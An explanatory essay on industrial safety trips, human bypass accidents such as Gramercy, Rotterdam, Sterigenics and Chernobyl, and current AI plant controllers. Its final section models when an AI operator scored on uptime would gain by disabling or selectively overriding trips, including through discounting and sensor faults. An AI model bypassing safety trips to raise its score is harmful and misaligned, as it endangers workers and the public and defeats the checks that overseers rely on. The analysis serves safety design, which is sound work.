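# Incentives for an AI plant operator to bypass safety trips

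## Safety trips, and what AI does in plants today

A safety trip is an automatic action that shuts down industrial equipment, or moves it to a safe state, when a measured value such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit. Human operators have a long record of disabling trips to keep production going. Companies now let AI systems run parts of some plants. An AI system scored on throughput or uptime might have the same incentive to disable trips, and it might be more able to do so and less likely to be noticed.

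In most plants, a trip is the third thing to act when a process goes wrong. In normal operation, the control system makes small continuous adjustments to hold each measurement near its target. If a measurement still drifts, an alarm alerts the operator. In *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, the safety engineer Foord describes the usual design assumption that the alarm comes early enough for the operator to correct the fault without losing production, and that the trip acts automatically if the operator does not correct it. A trip is one kind of interlock, which is logic that blocks or forces an action unless stated conditions hold.

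### One trip, from sensor to reset

Public documents describe, part by part, the emergency shutdown, or trip, of a Westinghouse nuclear reactor, a common American design. A sensor measures a quantity such as the pressure of the cooling water and sends a signal to a rack of instruments, where a device called a bistable changes state when the signal crosses a limit. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*, the bistable then actuates relays in two parallel sets of logic, known as trains. Several sensors measure the same quantity, and a logic card in each train checks whether enough of the relays have actuated, so that one odd reading does not stop the reactor. If enough have, the trip signal goes to another card, the undervoltage driver, which opens the reactor trip breakers. Those breakers carry the current that holds the control rods above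 the core. Once they open, the rods drop under their own weight, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

In a chemical plant, the same chain usually ends at a valve. An electric current keeps a small pilot valve open, which supplies the compressed air that holds a large valve open against a spring. When the logic cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the large valve, shutting off the feed or fuel.

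After a trip, the equipment stays down even when the measurement returns to normal. Trips normally need a manual reset, as Foord notes, whereas alarms clear by themselves. The reset gives someone a chance to find out what happened before the plant restarts.

Both chains work by cutting power, which engineers call "de-energize to trip". According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the undervoltage driver in the Westinghouse design switches off a 48-volt supply. A cut wire, a blown fuse or a dead battery therefore stops the plant, just as a trip signal would. If the trip required power to work, a broken wire could go unnoticed until the plant needed the trip. Foord gives the example of the 2009 disaster at the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia, where the gates at the turbine inlets needed power to close. The power failed, the gates stayed open, and 75 people drowned.

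Some safety equipment cannot work this way. An emergency cooling pump has to start, which takes power, so the same Westinghouse system switches 48 volts on for such equipment. The principle also does not cover every fault inside the electronics. NRC (1985) warned reactor owners about short circuits in the undervoltage boards. One failed board removed the redundancy of the automatic trip, and two could remove the automatic trip itself. In a separate analysis of the system, the NRC considered five known failures in an estimated 90 reactor-years, or about one every 18 reactor-years.

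### Why the safety system stands apart

The parts that carry out a trip form a safety system with its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. Engineers keep it separate from the control system mainly because danger often starts with a control failure. If a tank's level sensor sticks at a low reading, for example, the controller keeps adding liquid. A trip that used the same sensor would never fire, but one with its own sensor would stop the flow. Engineers also retune and reprogram control systems often, and each change could break the trips if they shared that software.

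US rules for nuclear reactors treat the separation of protection from control as basic and give it its own design criterion (number 24), next to one on the ways a protection system may fail (number 23), according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. Practice in the process industries is less uniform, and some plants keep part of their interlock logic inside the control system. This difference matters for an AI operator, meaning an AI system that chooses control actions or setpoints for a plant. An AI operator that can write only to the control system may drive the process towards a limit, but it cannot change what happens at that limit if the trip sits in separate hardware.

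### Bypasses and spurious trips

A bypass is any step, authorized or not, that stops a trip from acting while the plant keeps running. Examples include turning a key switch, fitting a jumper wire, changing a software setting and chaining a valve open.

Plants need some bypasses. To test a trip, a technician feeds the logic a false reading and watches the response. The test shuts the plant down unless the technician first bypasses the final valve or breaker. Removing a failed sensor for repair also requires a bypass, as do some start-ups. For example, a pump with a low-flow trip has no flow until it is running, so the trip would prevent it from starting unless the trip is bypassed for the first few seconds.

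A legitimate bypass is limited in scope and time. One NRC text on the Westinghouse trip breakers describes tight limits. Each breaker has two devices that can open it, one triggered by losing voltage and the other by receiving it. If either device fails, the plant may run on the other for up to 48 hours, because the NRC has high confidence that the remaining device would work for that long. Staff may bypass the breaker only for as long as the repair takes.

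Bypasses cause trouble when people leave them in place longer than needed. Foord reports a plant where liquefied natural gas at −160 °C leaked into a pipe made of ordinary mild steel, which turns brittle at such temperatures. Staff discovered the leak just before anything escaped from the pipe. Someone had recently tested the low-temperature trip and left it in the test position, without meaning to disable it. A similar mistake preceded the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England.

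Trips also fire when the plant is not in danger, and these are called spurious trips. A real demand is an event that puts the plant in danger, so that it needs the trip. De-energize-to-trip designs make spurious trips more common, because a loose wire is enough to cause a shutdown. These shutdowns cost money. Foord reprints a fictional story, based on real events, in which a scaffolder slips and closes the air supply to a valve. The valve shuts, the reactor downstream trips, and the operator struggles to keep the rest of the plant running because that can save £20,000 an hour.

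Engineers balance missed demands against spurious trips by letting several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real demand and a 1% chance of giving a false signal over some period, and the sensors fail independently. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, the chance of a missed demand falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a spurious trip rises to about 2%. If both must agree, the chance of a missed demand is about 2% and the chance of a spurious trip is 0.01%. Three sensors with a majority vote bring both figures down to about 0.03%, which is why two-out-of-three voting is common. However, the sensors may not fail independently, because one wrong calibration procedure can affect all three.

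Voting reduces spurious trips but does not eliminate them, and when a trip fires, the control room may have no quick way to tell whether it is spurious. Where real demands are rare, staff may learn most of what they know about a trip from false ones. Procedures can also build in the suspicion that an alarm is false. Foord notes that in the first Channel Tunnel fire, the written response to the alarm began with a check that it was not false, which helped to delay the warning to the train driver.

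### What AI operators control now

Two industrial deployments, both from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, use reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The reward is the program's objective. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor there, called the design of this reward "the key to reinforcement learning" when Yokogawa (2023) announced the first deployment.

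That one runs a distillation column at a plant of ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not done well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how the AI took over. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the AI moved the valves itself, at first for 35 days in early 2022, during which nobody had to take over. Yokogawa says the AI uses 40% less steam than manual control.

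Fixed rules limit what the AI at Yokkaichi can do, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier" and that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. That record comes only from the supplier and its customer. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that nervous operators telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff now put its reliability at 100%. Such confidence may be deserved, but it also tends to make people watch less closely.

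The second, larger deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) installed several coordinated AI agents there that directly control acid gas removal, the stage that strips contaminants such as hydrogen sulphide from raw natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and reported early savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, along with much less manual intervention by operators. It says it connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to make use of the safety functions already there. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, makes the firmer claim that the interlocks "remained fully intact", but cites no source for it. Neither Yokogawa nor the magazine explains whether the trips are in separate safety hardware or in the control system the agents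 use.

At both sites, the companies say they aim for stability, product quality and savings of energy and materials. Neither company describes a reward for throughput or for avoiding shutdowns, so these sites provide little evidence of how an AI operator would behave if its score depended on either.

### Nuclear plants

US nuclear power stations have adopted AI quickly, mostly for paperwork. Almost all of the country's 94 operating reactors gained the option of using AI in 2026, and most have begun to do so, according to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The main new product is an assistant called NIVA. According to its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), NIVA answers questions from industry documents and finds records of similar events at other plants, and a troubleshooting guide is in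 development. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also describes a tool for accessing large volumes of documents. None of these functions involves access to the controls, and Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for the foreseeable future.

Fierce Network's opinion article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* reports that four US reactors already use AI in "live operational environments". That phrase could describe either a search tool or a controller, so it does not establish that AI controls any equipment there. The article also reports that the NRC has written no rules specifically for AI and considers its existing rules sufficient.

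AI has moved a control rod in one American research reactor. PUR-1, at Purdue University in Indiana, produces about enough power to run ten microwave ovens. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes it as the only NRC-licensed reactor with all-digital controls. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, first with a conventional automatic loop and then with a reinforcement-learning model. The system moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the site handled the rods. The reactor's own safety system ran alongside and could override the controller.

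A related Purdue project puts a further limit inside the AI. According to March 2026 slides by the reactor's associate director (Chatzidakis, 2026), the software identifies the state of the reactor, uses fixed rules to narrow the list of permitted actions, forecasts the result of each one, scores the forecasts and takes the action with the highest score. It rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint. This filter is useful, but it depends on the same sensor data and forecasts as the choice it is meant to check, so it cannot replace a trip that has its own sensors.

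Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to demonstrate an autonomous, AI-driven reactor under the name PROMETHEUS, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a symposium at which US officials and others described AI that would design, build and run nuclear plants. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish magazine ETN that he knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval, though he was speaking of data networks, not process control.

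The companies and laboratories behind deployed AI operators have published no known case of one defeating a plant trip. But there are few deployments, the AI has little authority in them, and most reports come from the people who built or bought the systems. If an AI had avoided or weakened a trip, the incident would not be on the public record unless someone at the plant had noticed it.

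## Why human operators bypass trips

AI operators have almost no public record with safety trips, but human operators have a long one, and investigators have described some of their bypasses in detail. In the four accidents below, people used a switch, password, wire or procedure that the plant made available. They had work to finish and did not expect an accident.

### Bypasses that kept the plant running

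On 5 July 1999, an explosion at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, injured 29 people. The plant made alumina, the raw material for aluminium, from a slurry of bauxite ore and caustic soda. High-pressure steam heated the slurry in a row of vessels called digesters, and the pressure then fell in stages through nine flash tanks. If the pressure in a digester reached a limit, a trip cut off the steam and slurry. The flash tanks had spring-loaded relief valves to let excess steam out.

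According to *Nonfatal Exploding Vessels Accident*, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's investigation report, staff regularly defeated both the trips and the relief valves. Key switches in the control room let operators bypass the trip on a vessel that was down for maintenance, but Kaiser sometimes used them to keep feeding vessels that were already over pressure. The relief valves leaked because slurry hardened inside them, and the leaks slowed production. Staff stopped the leaks by closing the valves on either side, which also disabled the relief valves. Kaiser's documents required four working relief valves for the last three flash tanks. A check sheet from four weeks before the explosion shows five of the seven relief valves closed off. Several times in the previous year, the plant had run one of those tanks with all seven closed off.

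On the night of the explosion, a power failure stopped the pumps while gas-fired boilers kept sending steam. The control room operator reduced the steam and closed the valve that let slurry out of the digesters. About ten minutes after the power failed, his supervisor took over, bypassed the trip with the key switches and reopened the valve. This followed the company's policy of keeping the slurry moving with steam. Standing slurry could set solid in as little as 30 minutes, and the plant would then have to stop while workers cleaned out the vessels. The explosion came roughly 25 minutes after the supervisor took over.

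*Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019), an issue of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety bulletin for plant staff, the Process Safety Beacon, attributes the accident to a site habit of disabling safeguards to maintain production. It describes the high-pressure interlock as already bypassed, but the control room operator testified that the switches were still on when the power failed. If he was right, the supervisor bypassed the interlock in an emergency, in line with company policy. In both accounts, the purpose of the bypass was to avoid a shutdown.

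The trip protected the digesters, but the vessels that burst were further down the line. The closed relief valves and the relief pipes blocked with hardened slurry may therefore have done more harm than the bypassed trip. Investigators also blamed poor training. AIChE puts the damage at tens of millions of dollars. The government proposed penalties of $533,000, which Kaiser said it would challenge, according to EHS Today's *Kaiser Aluminum Faces $533,000 Penalty* (2000).

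Kaiser's managers knew about the bypasses and condoned them. Esso had tried to limit bypasses at its Rotterdam refinery, according to AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025). A furnace there heated a flammable liquid as it flowed through tubes. If the flow stopped while the burners stayed on, the tubes could overheat and burst, so a low-flow trip shut off the burner gas. Several years before the accident, Esso added a timer that ended any bypass of this trip after five minutes at low flow. But it left the older manual switches in place near the equipment, and these had no timer. Operators thought five minutes was too short for their work and routinely used the manual switches instead, without following the company's bypass procedure.

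In August 2017, the flow stopped while the trip was in manual bypass and the burners were still firing. A tube ruptured, and more than 100 tonnes of liquid escaped and burned inside the furnace. The fire injured nobody, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

The refinery's technical staff later studied the timer and concluded that five minutes had been enough. They may be right, but they reached that view after the event and away from the control room. According to SINTEF's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics*, which discusses the Dutch Safety Board's report, the operators faced far more high-priority alarms during the accident than the industry normally accepts. Operators dealing with that many alarms may need more than five minutes for a job that they could normally finish in that time. The refinery later changed its untimed switches to require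 a supervisor's key.

Safety bodies draw different lessons from the fire. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) advises against disabling a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient the trip may be. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) accepts that some start-ups need a bypass and recommends putting a timer on it. IChemE's rule is safer where a plant can follow it. But if a furnace cannot start with the trip active, someone will have to bypass the trip, and a timed bypass is much safer than an untimed one.

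### A safeguard that seemed unnecessary

In 2004, an explosion occurred at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, after people bypassed a safeguard they thought had no purpose that day. The plant sterilized medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas. After each cycle, a pump drew gas out of the chamber, and the control software ran a series of "gas washes", which filled the chamber with nitrogen or air and emptied it again. The door opened only after the washes. The washes were steps in an automatic sequence rather than a trip, but skipping them had the same effect as bypassing a trip.

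According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Report Sterigenics* (2006), technicians had been looking for a fault in one chamber since the morning. They found nothing wrong, ran a final test with 125 pounds of gas, and wanted to put the chamber back into service. They asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes, because the chamber held no products and they believed the washes only removed gas that products had absorbed. The supervisor agreed and gave a technician the password that let him skip to the end of the cycle.

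The first evacuation removed only about 60% of the gas. The Board estimates that the chamber still contained about 18% ethylene oxide, which can explode in air at 2.6%. When the technician opened the door a few inches, the ventilation carried the gas to a pollution-control device with an open flame. The flame ran back along the duct and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the explosion disrupted operations for nine months. Three to seven people usually worked near the chambers during a shift, but by luck nobody was there at the time.

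Of the ten employees investigators interviewed about the washes, only the managers and senior engineers knew that the washes were essential even in an empty chamber. No instrument measured the gas in the chamber, so the technician had no reading that could have shown him his mistake. The plant's 1993 hazard study covered the case of a door opening with gas inside, but listed the consequence as "no effect" because the automatic controls were expected to prevent it. Yet anyone with the password could override the interlocks in those controls. After a similar explosion at a sister plant in 1997, the company decided that the same accident could not happen in Ontario, partly because the chambers there were automated.

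### Which disabled protections mattered at Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the best-known case of operators disabling safety equipment, but it is weaker evidence about bypasses than most retellings suggest. An explosion destroyed the plant's fourth reactor during a test on 26 April 1986. That year an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), relying on what Soviet experts told it, reported that the staff had disabled three protections. It believed that one of them, a trip that shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped, would have saved the plant.

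The group changed its mind in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the evidence.

| Protection | Did the rules permit staff to disable it? | Effect on the accident, in the 1992 view |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, which they had | Probably none |
| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | The group gives two answers | Probably none, because a second level of protection stayed active |
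| Trip on loss of both turbines | Yes, and at low power the rules required it | An active trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |

According to one passage of the IAEA document, operators technically broke the rules by not resetting the level at which the water-level trip acted. A later passage states that disabling the trip would have been allowed, but that nobody did so.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff disabled the turbine trip so that they could repeat the test if necessary, and the only likely effect was to delay the accident by 39 seconds. A trip should make a reactor safer, but by the time of the test an emergency shutdown was itself dangerous because the staff had raised almost all the control rods. Each rod in this design had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to fall,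 the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power there could rise before the absorbing part arrived.

The more important limit was the minimum number of rods, or their equivalent, that had to remain in the core. The staff broke this limit without bypassing a trip, because no trip enforced it. The control room had no convenient display of the figure, and the staff did not know that falling below the limit made the reactor unstable.

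The IAEA group still criticized the operators. They had run the reactor for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling blocked, much longer than the test needed, and they changed the test plan on the spot. The group also thought disabling protection was treated "rather lightly" by the staff and in the written procedures. Staff could bypass some trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. After the accident, reactors of this type received a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection.

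According to *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, later writing on the accident rarely reflects this revised account. Chernobyl is good evidence that staff could bypass protections easily, and often with permission, but poor evidence that a bypassed trip caused the disaster.

### How common bypasses are

Accident files cannot show how often people bypass trips or what share of bypasses end badly. An investigation usually starts because something went wrong, and few people record a bypass that ended well. Evidence can be missing even after an accident. Kaiser produced no dated check sheet for its relief valves from the four weeks before the explosion, and 28 of the 30 subpoenaed company officials refused to testify. Investigators can also give a bypass too much weight, as the IAEA's advisers did in 1986.

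Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking about working practice in general. Germany's statutory accident insurers ran a large survey project on factory machines. On these machines, a guard is typically a cover or door around moving parts, and an interlock stops the machine when someone opens the guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) explains that when the project began, nobody had a reliable estimate of how often people defeated such devices, and the reasons were unclear. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, 2006) reports that the project's two surveys involved more than 1,000 workplace safety specialists.

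The project's most quoted figure is 37%, but accounts differ on what it measures. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization, the specialists estimated that people defeated protective devices, permanently or some of the time, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. *Machine safety* (2012), in the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief, says that people defeated about 37% of the protective devices themselves. A machine can have several devices, so these claims differ. In both accounts, the figure is an estimate by specialists, not a count by inspectors.

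People defeated guards to make work simpler or faster. KANBrief adds that many machines lacked a safe way to set up, make adjustments or find faults, and that people defeated the guards on newer machines as well as old ones.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2019 and 2022. They found their 839 respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals, online magazines and social media, according to DGUV, so people with a particular interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply. EUROGIP's *handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) reports tampering on more than a quarter of machines, about 10,000 injuries a year, and managers who mostly tolerated the tampering. The lower share may reflect a difference in who the two surveys reached rather than a decline in tampering.

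These percentages do not apply directly to trips in a chemical plant or power station, because a machinist may open a guard many times a day, whereas a process operator may see a particular trip act once in several years. But the insurers' findings suggest that danger to oneself is not enough to stop people from bypassing protection, since the person who defeats a machine guard is often the one whose hand is at risk.

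### Assessing the incentive before anyone acts on it

Designers can look in advance for reasons people might defeat a safeguard. An article in the trade magazine Manufacturing Automation argues that a rational worker would not defeat a guard, and a rational employer would not permit it, unless one of them had something to gain. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, calls for designers to check for such a gain. According to DGUV, the German insurers' research institute also publishes a matrix for assessing the incentive.

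The assessment begins by listing every task people do on the machine, including setup, cleaning and fault-finding as well as production. For each task, the designer asks whether a person can do it with the interlock working, and what they would gain by defeating the interlock, such as speed, a better view, less effort or fewer interruptions.

Take a computer-controlled milling machine that cuts metal only while its door is closed. The entries below are an invented example.

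| Task | Can a person do it with the interlock working? | Gain from defeating the interlock | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a batch of identical parts | Yes | A few seconds per part | Low |
| Setting up a new part | Yes, but with many stops to open the door | A close view of the tool, and far fewer stops | High |
| Finding the cause of a vibration | Not reliably, because the fault appears only while cutting | A chance to see and hear the fault | High |
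| Clearing metal chips | Yes, once the tool has stopped | A short wait avoided | Moderate |

The designer first tries to remove the incentive. A setup mode could let the tool turn slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a switch. A camera near the tool could help with the vibration, and a faster brake would shorten the wait before clearing chips. If some incentive remains, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat, for example with a coded switch that a spare magnet cannot activate, or with checks for signals that make no sense.

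The order matters because a stronger lock leaves the worker with the same problem. At Rotterdam, the timer restricted one kind of bypass, but the operators still believed they needed more time, so they used another switch. An assessment of this kind could have caught the mismatch if the designers knew how the operators actually worked, but might have missed it if they relied only on the written procedure.

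### When income depends on output

An incentive to avoid a shutdown can also come from outside the plant. In the 1980s, some American states tied part of an electricity company's income to the performance of its nuclear reactors. The NRC reviewed these schemes because they might affect safety by influencing operating decisions and the company's finances.

Suppose a company pays a penalty if its reactor produces less than 80% of its maximum output over a year, equivalent to 292 days at full power. In December, the company expects to finish the year with 293. Then a pump begins to vibrate, though still within the permitted range. A three-day shutdown to inspect it would cost three days of sales and trigger the penalty. In March, the same shutdown would have looked much cheaper, because the company would have had months to make up the lost output.

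The regulator, the NRC, was concerned about decisions like this. Its licence conditions already set rules for operation and maintenance, but it thought that financial schemes could influence a company's choices where those conditions did not apply. It did not regard rewards for production as an immediate threat, but it wanted the schemes to give safety as much weight as production and wanted someone to examine them for future risks.

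The Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a draft policy, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1990), for public comment. Its chairman, Kenneth Carr, approved publication but thought the policy unnecessary at the time, according to an agency memo. In a later paper (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1991), staff recommended a final version that would take effect on publication, with letters to the federal and state bodies that regulate electricity companies. The policy warned about how economic incentives could affect safety, but it did not measure how often they had kept an unsafe reactor running.

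### Why the same behaviour recurs

A trip disrupts work immediately, while the accident it guards against is rare and may never happen. At Gramercy, the supervisor had perhaps 20 minutes before the slurry might start to set. At Sterigenics, the technicians could have the chamber back that afternoon. In *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error*, the safety engineers Roche and Summers (2019) describe the same imbalance in maintenance work, where people see the benefit of a shortcut immediately but an accident seems unlikely and far off. They doubt that harsher penalties help much, since everyone already knows that an accident could be terrible. They suggest that spending more time acknowledging the benefits of following the rules might work better. Their advice is plausible but largely untested, since it draws mainly on professional experience and discussion with other engineers.

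A bypass can also harm people other than those who would bear the cost of a trip. At Gramercy, three of the severely injured workers were outside closing valves on orders from supervisors in the control room.

Spurious trips make the imbalance worse because staff learn from them that a trip is probably false. AIChE notes that designers typically expect a real demand on a safeguard less than once a year. If a trip faces one real demand in ten years and fires spuriously twice a year, an operator who assumes that every trip is false will be right 20 times out of 21. None of the four accidents clearly began with this distrust. The closest example is Gramercy, where some relief valves opened at such low pressures that staff closed them off for months.

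People may also misunderstand what the protection is for. More caution would not necessarily have helped the Sterigenics technicians, because they believed the gas had gone. Someone who believes that sees no danger in avoiding the delay.

The means of bypassing trips were readily available in all four cases. Plants need some bypass devices, so they cannot remove them all. But when staff can use a device without a time limit or a second person's approval, its use can easily become routine.

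Each bypass that ends well makes the next one easier to justify. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) warns that uneventful bypasses can give staff a false sense of security. Roche and Summers write that shortcuts can become part of a site's culture when managers rarely punish them or rarely reward people for doing the job properly.

Bypassing a trip can seem safe for a long time. Suppose that a real demand on the trip comes once a year on average, and that a crew bypasses the trip for one hour every week. If the demands come at random, one will fall within a bypass about once in 170 years, so a crew could do this for a whole career without seeing it go wrong.

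In practice, demands on a trip are more likely while it is bypassed, because people bypass trips during start-ups, repairs and breakdowns. At Gramercy, the power failure that drove up the pressure also gave the supervisor his reason to bypass the trip. Even a hundred uneventful bypasses during steady running would have given him very little evidence about the risk of bypassing it then.

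## When bypassing a trip raises an AI operator's score

Only some of the reasons people bypass trips would apply to an AI operator. A review described in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) sorts 72 possible incentives for bypassing machine guards into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or safeguard itself, behaviour and corporate climate. The productivity incentives would apply, because a score based on throughput or uptime falls whenever a trip stops the plant. So would faults in the safeguard, since a spurious trip reduces production as much as a real one. Most of the others would not, because an AI operator does not get tired or look for its colleagues' approval, which seems to matter a good deal to people. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents put the share of machines with defeated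 safeguards at 33% in companies whose managers tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they did not. Habit is also mostly a human reason, although an AI trained to copy operators' recorded actions could copy their bypasses too. Fear of injury, which deters at least some people from bypassing trips, would not restrain an AI operator.

### When a blanket bypass pays

Suppose an AI operator has a score measured in money and can disable one trip for a whole year. With the trip active, the plant stops every time the trip fires, whether or not the danger is real. With the trip disabled, those stops disappear, but a real demand may turn into an accident, and someone may discover the bypass. The bypass raises the score if the stops it avoids cost more than the accidents and penalties it risks, to the extent that the objective counts them:

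(s + d) × C > w × d × q × L + p × P

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Spurious trips a year | 2 |
| d | Real demands a year | 0.1 (one in ten years) |
| C | Cost of one trip | $22,000 |
| q | Chance that an unprotected real demand becomes an accident | 0.5 |
| L | Loss from an accident | $20 million |
| w | Share of that loss that the objective counts | To be found |
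| p | Chance that someone detects the bypass during the year | 0 |
| P | Penalty if they do | Not needed when p is 0 |

These values are illustrative, and none comes from a real plant. The $22,000 is the average loss per stop in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulated a chemical plant that lost about $399,000 over 18 stops. About 90% of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

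With these values, the bypass saves 2.1 × $22,000, or $46,200 a year. The expected loss from accidents is 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $1 million a year, so the plant's owner can expect to lose far more than the bypass saves. But the AI operator's score includes only the fraction w of that loss that the objective counts, so the bypass raises the score if w is below about 4.6%.

An objective could easily count less than that. One that measures only production leaves out injuries, damage to neighbouring property and most of the cost of rebuilding. An accident would still lower the score by stopping production, but if the lost production came to $600,000 over the period the objective covers, w would be 3% and bypassing the trip would raise the operator's score.

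Discounting can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards and losses by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step into the future. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a controller for a simulated polymer reactor with a factor of 0.9 and half-hour steps. Their study did not involve bypasses, but with the same settings, a loss 15 hours away would count for about 4% of its value, and a loss a day away for less than 1%. An AI operator trained this way could gain from avoiding a trip now even if its objective included the full loss from an accident tomorrow.

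Whether a bypass raises the operator's score also depends heavily on how often real demands occur. If they occur less often than about once in 227 years, the blanket bypass raises the score even when the objective counts the full $20 million. On these figures, the owner would save money by removing such a trip. The owner still has good reasons to keep it, because accidents kill people, which a loss figure may leave out, and because nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare events precisely.

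A higher trip cost also favors bypassing. A one-day stop at the £20,000 an hour in Foord's story would cost £480,000, enough to make the blanket bypass in the example pay even with the whole loss counted. However, a plant that earns that much would usually also lose more than $20 million in a serious accident.

Penalizing detected bypasses could remove the incentive. If the objective ignored accidents altogether, the expected penalty would have to exceed $46,200 a year to make the bypass unprofitable. The penalty itself would then have to exceed $462,000 if the chance of detection were 10%, or $4.62 million if it were 1%. An AI operator doesn't face job loss or prosecution, as a human who disables a trip might, so a penalty affects its choices only if it lowers the score that the AI learns to maximize.

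### Overriding only the trips that look false

An AI operator might use a selective bypass, leaving the trip active most of the time and overriding it only when it judges that the trip is spurious. Assume for simplicity that the AI recognizes every spurious trip but mistakes a share e of real demands for spurious ones. Assume too that the objective counts the full loss from an accident and that nobody detects the overrides.

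Overriding the two spurious trips saves $44,000 a year. Each real demand that the AI wrongly overrides brings an expected loss of $10 million, less the $22,000 that the trip itself would have cost. The selective bypass therefore pays if

e < (s × C) ÷ (d × (q × L − C)) = $44,000 ÷ $997,800

or about 4.4%. If the AI recognized only half of the spurious trips, it could afford to misjudge only about 2.2% of real demands.

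A selective bypass is harder to prevent than a blanket one. In the example, an objective that counts the whole loss is enough to keep a blanket bypass from raising the AI's score. A selective bypass can raise the score even under that objective, and it would also save the owner money if the AI's judgment were as good as this requires.

Improving an AI operator's ability to diagnose faults is desirable for other reasons, but it also strengthens the incentive to override trips. An AI that misjudges 4% of real demands gains only about $4,000 a year from overriding trips. At 1% the gain is about $34,000, and with perfect judgment it is $44,000. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a simple model of AI shutdown, a machine has less to gain from accepting shutdown the surer it is that it is right.

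A similar calculation applies to each trip as it happens. In the example, one trip in 21 is real, so an AI that overrode every trip would lose an average of about $476,000 each time to save $22,000. Overriding saves money on average only when the chance that the trip is real is below 0.22%, or about one in 450. The AI therefore needs strong evidence that this particular trip is false, beyond the fact that most trips are.

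It would be very difficult to show that an AI operator meets the 4.4% standard. The operator would have to judge about 67 real demands without a mistake before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 4.4%. At one real demand every ten years, a single trip would take about 670 years to produce that many. A simulator can produce 67 simulated demands in an afternoon, but only for faults that its designers thought to include.

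The calculation fails badly when the AI relies on the same faulty sensor that caused the danger. If a tank's level sensor sticks low and the separate trip fires, the control system still shows a half-empty tank, so the trip looks spurious to the AI because of the same fault that led to it.

One such fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation makes the controller's pressure reading 1.2 bar too low. When the true pressure reaches an interlock's limit of 4.0 bar, the controller reads 2.8 bar, just under its target of 3.0. The simulated interlocks use the true pressure and would still act, but an operator who trusted the controller's reading would conclude that the trip was unnecessary.

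A few such cases can undo the whole gain. Suppose failure of the relevant sensor causes one real demand in ten, and the AI misjudges all of these but only 2% of real demands when its sensors work. Its overall error rate is then 11.8%. Designers who tested its judgment only with working sensors would expect the selective bypass to save about $24,000 a year, but it would lose about $74,000.

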